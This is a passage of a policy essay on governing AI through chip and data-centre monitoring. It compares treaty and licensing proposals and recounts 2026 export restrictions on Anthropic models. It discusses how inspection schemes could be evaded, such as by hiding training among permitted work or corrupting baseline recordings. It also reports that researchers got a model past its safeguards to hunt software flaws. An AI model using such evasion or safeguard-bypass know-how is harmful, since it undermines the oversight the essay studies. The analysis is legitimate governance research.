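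Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach on the same type of chip. He recorded only the permitted work (answering requests and sitting idle) and had software flag anything that looked different. In the main test, the software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

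These results are impressive for such cheap equipment, but Kimpson used a single chip and a model with only 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. At the same false alarm rate, a site with 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore any alarm that doesn't appear on many chips at once, since a large training run occupies thousands, but a test on one chip can't show how well this would work. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson used a corrupted recording, the software could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

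A single power meter for a whole data centre would be far more practical than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes that such a meter could detect training in which all the chips work in step, and that hiding this training would be expensive. The result comes from a computer model and still needs to be tested in a real data centre.

Network monitoring targets the data that enter and leave a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that would sit on every cable to the outside world, hash all the traffic and send inspectors only the hashes. Inspectors could later pick some hashes at random and have the operator submit the original data to a secure facility, which would check the data against the declared work. If the operator had misreported one record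 in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of hitting a false one, however much traffic there was. The gateway would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the data centre, but it would not prevent the training itself.

Nobody has built the gateway yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway would reduce privacy. Inspectors would see only hashes, but the operator would have to keep the underlying data, including customers' conversations, for as long as the agreement required. The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations in the *New York Times* case suggests that others would soon want access to such an archive.

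A cruder option is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, because training a large model requires much faster links than answering customers' questions does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow inspectors to impose such limits.

### How inspectors can learn one fact and nothing else

No AI company is likely to let a rival government's inspectors read its model's weights. "Structured transparency" means arrangements that let someone learn an agreed fact from private data without seeing the rest or using the data for anything else. Chemical weapons inspections do this with covers and locked cabinets, but AI inspections would need something more technical.

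Inspectors could test models on secure hardware. Some chips can run a program in a sealed part of memory that even the machine's owner can't read, and then sign a statement of exactly which program ran. A developer could load an encrypted model, and the inspectors could load a secret test, such as one of its knowledge about making viruses. Only the score would come out, so the inspectors would not see the model and the developer could not train it to pass that particular test.

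This requires both sides to trust the chip, and the Chinese government has little reason to trust an American one. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique good enough to rule out sabotage by a highly capable state during a chip's design or manufacture. Their gateway avoids the problem by splitting the light in an optical fibre, so that the operator gets an exact copy of everything the inspectors receive and can confirm that it contains only hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest that rival states could also analyse sensitive data on a small group of computers that both guard.

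Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For example, a developer could publish a hash of a model's weights and prove that the model behind that hash scores below an agreed limit on a test. But constructing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation it verifies. Shavit judged in 2023 that related cryptographic methods were too inefficient for frontier training runs. Proofs may become practical sooner for smaller claims, such as whether a company's chips match its entry in a registry.

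Verification methods, however private, can show only that a developer followed a rule. Baker and colleagues stress that someone still has to work out whether the rule addresses the danger. A model could stay under a limit on computing power, or pass every agreed test, and still be very good at designing pathogens.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so anyone cheating would have to evade all six. But they expect that determined states could evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. They think governments could start using the other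 three with relatively little preparation.

A whistleblower programme needs a safe way to report, protection from retaliation and preferably a reward. How well it works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87% when 200 people know and 18% when 20 people know. As AI takes over more of the research at leading companies, fewer people will need to know, so whistleblowing may become less reliable just as the models become more dangerous.

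Interviews have a similar weakness, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse any improvement in lie detection. They also worry that verification in general could centralize information and power. One of their remedies is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action, which is also how Buterin would prevent abuse of his global off switch.

### How long chips remain a bottleneck

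Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The proposals can therefore control a dangerous capability only while training a model with that capability requires that many chips.

Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice developers might achieve 40% of that. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run would take

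10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess that the computing power needed to get the same result falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an older estimate of twofold to sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues for a much higher rate. MIRI wants an international halt to frontier AI development.

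To see what this means for inspectors, suppose that 50 organizations own at least 29,000 of these chips, and that ten times as many organizations own enough chips each time the number needed falls tenfold. Both assumptions are invented, but small owners probably do greatly outnumber large ones.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after 3 years | Owners to watch | Chips needed after 6 years | Owners to watch |
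|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3,600 | 400 | 450 | 3,200 |
| 3-fold | 1,070 | 1,350 | 40 | 36,000 |
| 10-fold | 29 | 50,000 | less than 1 | everyone with a chip |
| 50-fold | less than 1 | everyone with a chip | less than 1 | everyone with a chip |

By Epoch AI's best guess, the run would need only 1,000 chips after about a year and a half, and only a few servers after three years. After six years, one chip could finish it in three days. Chip performance per dollar also improves by about 49% each year, so the cost would fall even faster than the table shows.

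The decline may be slower for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain comes from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a tiny training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Somebody with 29 chips may therefore gain less than the average suggests. However, the paper's extrapolation to frontier scale is bold, since its experiments were at least 100,000 times smaller.

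Part of the gain also comes from distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the computing power. Distillation would be harder for small developers if companies restricted access to their strongest models. Tenfold gains every year for six years would mean a millionfold improvement, which is a lot to expect from a trend that nobody has measured well.

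Inspectors could still watch the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so the newest models will probably need huge data centres for some time. Toner's argument implies that inspectors would still see each new capability when it first appears but lose track of it later.

A year and a half is short, but it is still two or three times the current gap between closed models and the best open ones. So for now, dangerous capabilities spread mainly because well-equipped laboratories publish their models, and only later because small groups can afford to train their own. Governments could gain more time from the chip bottleneck by using inspections to identify dangerous models before release and keeping those models' weights private, which might add about a year to the adaptation buffer.

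### What chip monitoring misses

Chip monitoring can do very little about a model that is already public. Barnett notes that a model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. To control the use of such a model, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. Inspectors of large sites would also miss most fine-tuning.

Limits on training also don't account for improvements that come from running a model for longer. Many models now give better answers when they use more computing power on each question, so a model trained within the limit could become dangerous if somebody runs it for long enough. This is less worrying if reaching that point takes many chips, because they would probably be in data centres that inspectors already watch.

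Hidden sites are mainly a problem between governments. A state could keep chips in military facilities and refuse to let foreigners in, and even an honest state might struggle to prove that it had no secret data centre. As with nuclear weapons, inspectors would depend heavily on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. Barnett suggests that if developers learned to train a large model across many small sites, governments could monitor smaller groups of chips or have internet providers look for suspicious data transfers. Either measure would bring surveillance closer to ordinary users.

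Barnett thinks governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would have to restrict the research that lowers training costs. One way to enforce this, he thinks, would be to track researchers and interview them regularly. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so this would involve watching far fewer people than Bostrom's panopticon. It would still seriously restrict scientific freedom, and it would mean watching people because of what they know. A government that wanted to avoid this would have to accept that chip monitoring can restrain AI for only a limited time.

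Open models are easier for inspectors to check. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China that researchers anywhere can test a published model without special equipment or trust between governments. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree fairly easily on how dangerous such a model was, but neither government could withdraw it once it had been published.

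## Whether the narrow path is an actionable policy

Chip inspections could tell governments what AI developers are doing, but somebody still has to decide what developers may do and what happens if they break the rules. Suleyman and Bhaskar define the narrow path by the outcomes it avoids, which settles neither question. To be a policy, it would need at least five things:

1. An actor, meaning a named body with the authority to act.
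2. A trigger, meaning something observable that makes the actor act.
3. An instrument, such as a licence, an inspection or a fine.
4. A measure of success that could also reveal failure.
5. Limits that stop the control from growing.

A speed limit is an actionable policy. The police enforce it above a fixed speed and can fine drivers who exceed it. The number of road deaths shows roughly whether it works, and drivers can contest fines in court. Suleyman's own plan for AI has only some of these features. Other proposals are much more definite, though they generally cover how to control developers better than how to control whoever oversees them.

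### Suleyman's ten steps

Suleyman ends his book with ten steps toward containment, which begin with the people who build AI and widen to include the whole public:

1. Fund an "Apollo program" for safety research, and make companies spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety.
2. Have outsiders audit AI systems and try to make them fail.
3. Use choke points, such as the few companies that make advanced chips, to slow development and buy time.
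4. Get critics to help build the technology.
5. Create companies that pursue a social purpose as well as profit.
6. Have governments build technology themselves, license powerful systems, record the harm AI does, and tax automation.
7. Negotiate treaties, and set up an international audit authority.
8. Encourage developers to share their failures, so that others can learn from them.
9. Build a public movement that demands containment.
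10. Make the other nine steps work together.

Audits, licences and export controls are policy tools that governments already use in other industries. They would mostly affect AI companies, chip makers and cloud providers, and would give power to national regulators and the new audit authority. The steps about critics, culture and movements are closer to hopes than policies, since no government can create a public movement by decree.

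The biggest gap is that it's unclear who should act. In their review for Issues in Science and Technology, Mitcham and Fuchs notice that Suleyman keeps writing about what "we" must do, and that the word can mean the book's two authors, AI researchers, the West or all of humanity. Suleyman admits that "there is no functional 'we' here" and makes building one the purpose of the ninth step. But a movement usually needs a demand that a particular body can grant, and the steps don't define how dangerous a model must be before anyone has to license or withhold it.

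Suleyman told Heuer (2024), in *AI and society*, that no element of containment "is easy or has obvious precedents". He is right that containment won't be easy, but he is too pessimistic about precedents, because nuclear and chemical inspectors have been doing something like his second and seventh steps for decades. His ten steps are best understood as an agenda from which others could write policies.

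### Twenty years without superintelligence

ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, gave its 2024 plan almost the same name as Suleyman's idea. *A Narrow Path* has a more specific aim, to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. Countries would first pass their own restrictions, then create international institutions to keep rivalry from destroying those restrictions, and finally develop the science needed to build powerful AI that people can control.

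ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, says in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* that a fixed 20-year period forces planners to ask whether their measures would hold for that long, instead of whether they would help a little. Success would be hard to judge before the 20 years were over, but inspectors could check every year on the plan's proposed cap on the computing power of each data centre. With the cap in place, anyone who broke the rules would need a known length of time to train a forbidden model. Nuclear inspectors similarly estimate how quickly a country could build a bomb.

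ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a separate brief, proposes specific thresholds. A developer would need a licence for any training run of more than 10²⁵ operations. Data centres and cloud companies would need one if their chips could do more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is about 100 H100s, and they would have to identify their customers. At 40% efficiency, an unlicensed site just below that limit would take about eight years to reach 10²⁵ operations. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would need a third kind of licence, approved automatically unless they make the model significantly more capable. That licence would be very difficult to enforce for open-weight models.

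The plan also bans certain abilities, regardless of how much computing power went into the model. A LessWrong reader objected that the ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems would be too unpopular to enact. ControlAI replied that the ban covers only systems found by mathematical optimization, not software that people write. Another reader pointed out that this still includes nearly all useful modern AI, such as ChatGPT. The second reader seems to be right, and a ban this broad would outlaw much of what AI companies already do with their own models.

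ControlAI wants governments to monitor developers, data centres and large customers. National regulators could revoke licences, shut models down and prosecute offenders, while an international agency oversaw the countries. A joint laboratory called GUARD would do research too dangerous for private companies and share the safe results with member countries. GUARD would therefore have better AI than anyone else, which is one of the conditions that Davidson and colleagues think could make a coup possible. Miotti expects that GUARD would give some results only to member governments, so citizens would depend on those governments to hold one another accountable.

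Miotti responds to fears of authoritarian control by arguing that hardly anyone calls it totalitarian to ban people from building nuclear weapons in their backyards. He adds that if AI spreads more widely now, there will be more surveillance later, so people who value privacy should want restrictions early. This is a good argument for controlling a few data centres now instead of millions of computers later, but it does not ensure that the control stays limited to data centres.

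### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, relies much less on trust between governments. Its nonproliferation proposals are fairly conventional. Governments would track AI chips, and companies would guard the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards against misuse. These measures would mostly involve watching chip buyers, AI companies and their staff.

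The deterrence part is more unusual. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a state saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI, it would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking it or, in an extreme case, bombing its data centres. If every state expects sabotage, none has much reason to seek such power. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

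The great advantage of deterrence by threat of sabotage is that it requires no formal agreement. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that AI companies' security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to see what the companies were doing and sabotage it. It is also unclear what would justify an attack. A government might mistake a large but ordinary training run for a bid for dominance, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

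Barnett and Scher compare this approach with three others and rate four dangers as low, medium or high:

| Approach | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American government project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

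These are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who work for an organization that campaigns for the halt. Yet even they judge, in the last column, that the danger of lasting authoritarian rule would be no lower under a halt than under light regulation.

Under deterrence, national leaders, intelligence agencies and armed forces would hold the power, and all of them are hard for courts or voters to supervise. The main restraint on them would be fear of retaliation, which might protect a rival government but would do little for a citizen whose messages an agency had read while looking for secret AI projects.

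### A treaty that counts chips

Barnett and Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has drafted the most detailed of these proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model at 10²³. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present, would each have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² operations would need no permission.

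MIRI's proposed treaty is strict enough that it would have forbidden training both DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, and MIRI would allow exceptions for applications such as medical tools and self-driving cars.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few private individuals. Running at 40% efficiency, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴ operations, but 18 days to reach the lower threshold of 10²². The limit would therefore do much more to prevent secret training runs above the upper threshold than those just above the lower one.

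The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and better AI chips. Like Barnett's idea of tracking researchers, this would mean monitoring people because of what they know. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the most relevant work.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would manage inspections and propose changes to the rules. Other countries could join but would not get a seat on the council, and countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips from members. For a country like Brazil or Nigeria, this would be even less equal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has five privileged members instead of two.

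MIRI designed the treaty for a world in which no existing model is dangerous enough to need controls on its use. MIRI says that if someone had already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm, governments would have to control how models are run as well as trained, which would be more invasive. OpenAI now rates two of its models as "Critical" for hacking. The treaty might still prevent superintelligence, but a version that controls only training may already be out of date for cyberattacks. Like other limits on training, the treaty would also do little about open models that people have already downloaded.

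### Release by tested risk

Özcan and colleagues propose a much more modest policy in which government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would agree on tests and danger levels. Developers would then release each model as openly as its test results allowed. Most models could stay fully open. Developers could give approved researchers the weights of a riskier model, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model on a protected system without being able to copy it. Developers would keep the most dangerous models closed.

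Sharing weights with approved researchers is riskier than it sounds. If 1,000 people had copies and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking theirs in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63%. Leaked medical records seriously harm the patients they describe, whereas a leaked model makes a dangerous capability available to everyone. The protected system therefore looks like a better choice for any model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

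Tiered release would involve monitoring developers and the researchers who ask for special access, but not the public. Safety institutes would define what counts as dangerous, but Özcan and colleagues don't propose numerical thresholds, and most of these institutes can't force a developer to do anything. As an example of what happens without common rules, Özcan and colleagues cite an update to R1 that DeepSeek published in 2025, within weeks of Anthropic releasing Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against weapons misuse. The update scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so the update was not necessarily as dangerous as Opus 4, but DeepSeek didn't have to check before releasing it.

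The plan addresses open release, currently the fastest way dangerous capabilities spread. It would barely reduce the public's privacy. If the Chinese government required the same tests, the plan could work well for several years. Without China, it would mainly restrict laboratories whose models are not the most downloaded.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Actor | Trigger | Instrument | Measure of success | Limits on control |
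|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's ten steps | Mostly an undefined "we" | None fixed | Audits, licences, export controls, treaties | None fixed | A warning against overreach, and public pressure |
| ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* | National regulators, then an international agency | Computing power and forbidden abilities | Licences, bans, shutdowns | No superintelligence for 20 years | Regulators independent of politicians |
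| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Rival governments | A rival's bid for dominance | Chip tracking, security, sabotage | No state gains overwhelming power | Mainly fear of retaliation |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, or more than 16 chips | Inspections, bans, sanctions | No superintelligence until it is safe to build | Mutual vetoes, and emergency changes that lapse after 30 days |
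| Tiered release | Safety institutes and developers | Test results, with levels still to be set | Limits on who gets the weights | None fixed | Narrow scope |

MIRI's treaty passes most of these tests, and Suleyman's steps pass the fewest. The treaty isn't necessarily the best policy, since a clear plan can still be too costly or politically impossible. But when a plan is clear, critics can at least say which part is wrong.

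Suleyman is more open to the complaint that the narrow path can't guide anyone because it has no measurable limits. A government that bans open weights and one that subsidizes them could both claim to be on it. Suleyman could reply that many good policies began as vague aims. Central banks pursued stable prices for decades before most of them adopted a target such as 2% inflation. This is a fair defence of a book from 2023, but governments now need a similarly measurable target for AI.

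Governments could measure both edges of the narrow path, at least roughly. For catastrophe, testers can record how many months pass between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its release in an open model, and whether defenders have finished protecting the likely targets by then. For dystopia, an auditor could count the people a policy monitors who have neither done anything suspicious nor sought access to anything dangerous. That number would be close to zero for tiered release and in the billions for Bostrom's panopticon. Neither measure captures everything that matters, but a government would have difficulty claiming to stay on the path if it monitored more such people every year.

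### Thresholds that must keep falling

As training becomes more efficient, a limit on computing power has to fall to keep giving the same protection. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI assumes, its 16-chip limit would have to drop below one chip within three years, and at Epoch AI's tenfold rate, within two.

LawAI, a legal research institute, also thinks fixed numbers are especially likely to become obsolete. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* concludes that regulators should use a threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, and should have a way of updating it. ControlAI proposes testing models against people who do paid work remotely. A model that outperformed them would count as having crossed the threshold, however little computing power it took to train. That would catch an unexpectedly efficient model, but only if its developer let somebody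 test it.

MIRI proposes stopping research that makes training more efficient. This is logical, but a discovery that fits in an email would be much harder to police than a building full of chips. MIRI admits that if efficiency kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. It says monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be morally undesirable.

So the authorities would at some point have to choose between keeping the level of safety constant and promising never to monitor ordinary people's computers. None of the proposals fully avoids this choice. Keeping the promise seems better, because a threshold that stopped falling would still have delayed the danger and given defenders time, while one that kept falling would lead to the mass surveillance that the narrow path is supposed to avoid.

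### Whether states would agree

MIRI concedes that the political will for its treaty does not yet exist. It estimates that if the United States stopped on its own, Chinese companies would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without restraining others, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

An agreement could also fail after both governments signed it. ControlAI's plan depends on regulators who are independent of politicians, which Chinese regulators are not. Local officials in China may also protect companies that bring in investment. In the 2010s, some did so by under-reporting air pollution, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Once China can make enough advanced chips for itself, the threat of losing foreign ones will no longer be a strong reason to comply. The United States is hardly more reliable, since it left the nuclear deal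 with Iran and its missile treaty with Russia.

People who want an agreement have two decent replies. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that restraint is much harder between countries than within one, but argues that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. The concentrated supply of chips would then give governments considerable leverage. The other reply is to start with more limited measures. MIRI suggests beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding restrictions later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty requiring strict oversight of development above a set amount of computing power, without halting it everywhere.

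A slower pace might also be easier to negotiate than a full stop. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group behind the scenario *AI 2027* published a plan that July to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". This would give society more time to adapt, but both sides would have to agree on a speed and then measure it, which may be harder than checking that a data centre is switched off.

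### Limits on the controllers

When critics say that a treaty like this would enable authoritarianism, MIRI replies that the alternative is worse. It argues that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and one to ten people might then control the most powerful technology in the world. That danger is serious, but a treaty could prevent it and still give inspectors too much power, so the treaty would need strong safeguards. MIRI suggests shared control between countries, narrow legal powers and transparency, and there are several proposals for making such promises more concrete.

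Expiry dates are the simplest safeguard. Under MIRI's treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Whether this works depends on how hard the power is to renew. The NSA's phone programme was renewed repeatedly for years despite its short deadlines, whereas under the treaty either country could end an emergency measure by refusing to extend it. The treaty itself would have no expiry date. It would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, and one condition for lifting it might be several years of success in solving safety problems. Governments could dispute for decades whether researchers had met that condition.

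Courts could protect people from regulators' bad decisions in individual cases. One reader of ControlAI's plan suggested giving regulators an off switch for AI models and letting companies sue for damages if a regulator used it needlessly. That would make officials more careful, though perhaps too careful in a real emergency. It would also give customers no way to sue, even though the people who relied on the two models Anthropic had to switch off in June 2026 had at least as much reason to complain as the company did. A better law would let customers challenge a shutdown order too, and would require a judge to review it within days.

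Published audits would help the public notice when control was growing. Suleyman wants auditors to examine AI companies, but they could also examine regulators. Each year an independent body could publish how many sites and people the regulator had monitored, how many alarms were false, what the monitoring had prevented, and who else had asked for the data. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's report on phone records shows how useful such audits can be. A president later dismissed members of that board, so any similar body would need rules that prevent a president from dismissing its auditors at will.

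Shared control is the most developed of these limits, but it can leave third parties unprotected. MIRI's treaty could require chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely. The American and Chinese vetoes would stop either government from using this power against the other, but the two could still agree to use it against a third country or a company they both disliked. Buterin's all-or-nothing off switch avoids part of this problem. For a more selective switch, at least one of the required signatures should come from outside the governments concerned, for example from a court.

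The law could also set a minimum threshold for monitoring that no regulator may lower. It might bar governments from monitoring consumer devices, or any group of fewer than 16 advanced chips, to enforce AI rules. Under MIRI's treaty, 16 is only a starting figure, and the technical body can propose a lower one. Lowering a fixed threshold would instead require a new treaty and a vote in each country's legislature. The threshold would leave a gap in enforcement that grew every year, but governments would have to accept that gap to keep a promise not to watch everybody.

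These limits would add delay and cost, and governments in a hurry would be tempted to postpone them. It would be much better to include them from the start, because once an agency has powers, staff and a budget, it has reasons to resist new restrictions, and its supporters can always point to a remaining danger.

### What voters say they want

Regulation of AI is popular in the United States. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 58% of American adults were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. In a Gallup poll the same year, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. According to MIRI, tens of thousands of people also signed a call that year to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. A petition shows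 only that some people feel strongly, but the polls suggest that a politician could propose licences or compulsory testing without great risk.

However, these questions left out possible drawbacks, such as higher prices, the loss of a favourite model or a foreign inspector in an American data centre. Support might shrink once people knew the drawbacks of a particular law.

Opinion on giving up privacy for safety is less stable, and the best evidence comes from polls about terrorism. Shortly after the attacks of September 2001, 55% of Americans told Pew that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Ten years later, only 40% thought so. In June 2013, just after Snowden's first leaks, 62% said it was more important to investigate terrorist threats than to avoid intruding on privacy. But approval of the government's collection of phone and internet data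 fell from 50% that summer to 40% by the following January, as people learned more about it.

If opinion about AI follows the same pattern, a major AI-assisted attack would make mass surveillance popular for a few years, long enough to pass laws that last for decades. A government that wants narrower controls would do well to pass them before such an attack, while most voters support regulation and few are frightened enough to accept mass surveillance.

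## Attempts to restrict access to AI models

Companies and governments have restricted access to AI models several times since 2019 without waiting for such laws. These restrictions have so far required very little surveillance of the public, mainly because a few companies held the models. Most of the restrictions were also brief or easy to get around.

### Three early attempts

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. For this staged release, OpenAI only had to keep a file private and choose some research partners. But two recent graduates had trained and published their own copy of the full model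 in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. GPT-2 also turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode is weak evidence of how staged release would work for a dangerous model.

In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama models only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files kept circulating, and in July it published Llama 2 for almost anyone to use. Özcan and colleagues' plan to share riskier models with approved researchers could fail in the same way.

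In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first American export rule on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models to most countries. The LessWrong post *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule exempted weights that anyone could download, so a company could have avoided it by publishing its model's weights. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

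### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend important software. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

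Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that Friday afternoon. An American official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter required the company to get an export licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

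The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way to get Fable 5 to look for software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders can check it. If it is right, the order did not stop anyone from getting the ability that prompted it, because Lutnick could not switch off Kimi, a Chinese model. His fear of foreign spies makes more sense for Mythos 5, which is much more effective at hacking in practice because it refuses less. But Anthropic was already giving Mythos 5 only to partners it had chosen.

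Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Checking their location would not have been enough, since the order covered a French student in Boston but not an American in Paris. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed nationality checks. A service with hundreds of millions of users could have to ask a great many of them for passports.

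On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that critics called the choice of trusted companies unfair and opaque. On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

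In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious use and to work with it on releasing future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. These are real gains, but the government could probably have got them by asking. Meanwhile, defenders had lost their best tool for finding flaws, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

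The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department had never before treated remote access to an AI model as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

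Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He added that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

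Kessler was referring to companies that ignore an executive order of 2 June, under which developers can volunteer to show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. After what happened to Anthropic, few American companies will regard this as entirely voluntary. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the government has not published its framework. Such a system requires hardly any surveillance, but companies and the public can't tell what the rules are or whether officials apply them equally.

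### The July debate over Chinese open models

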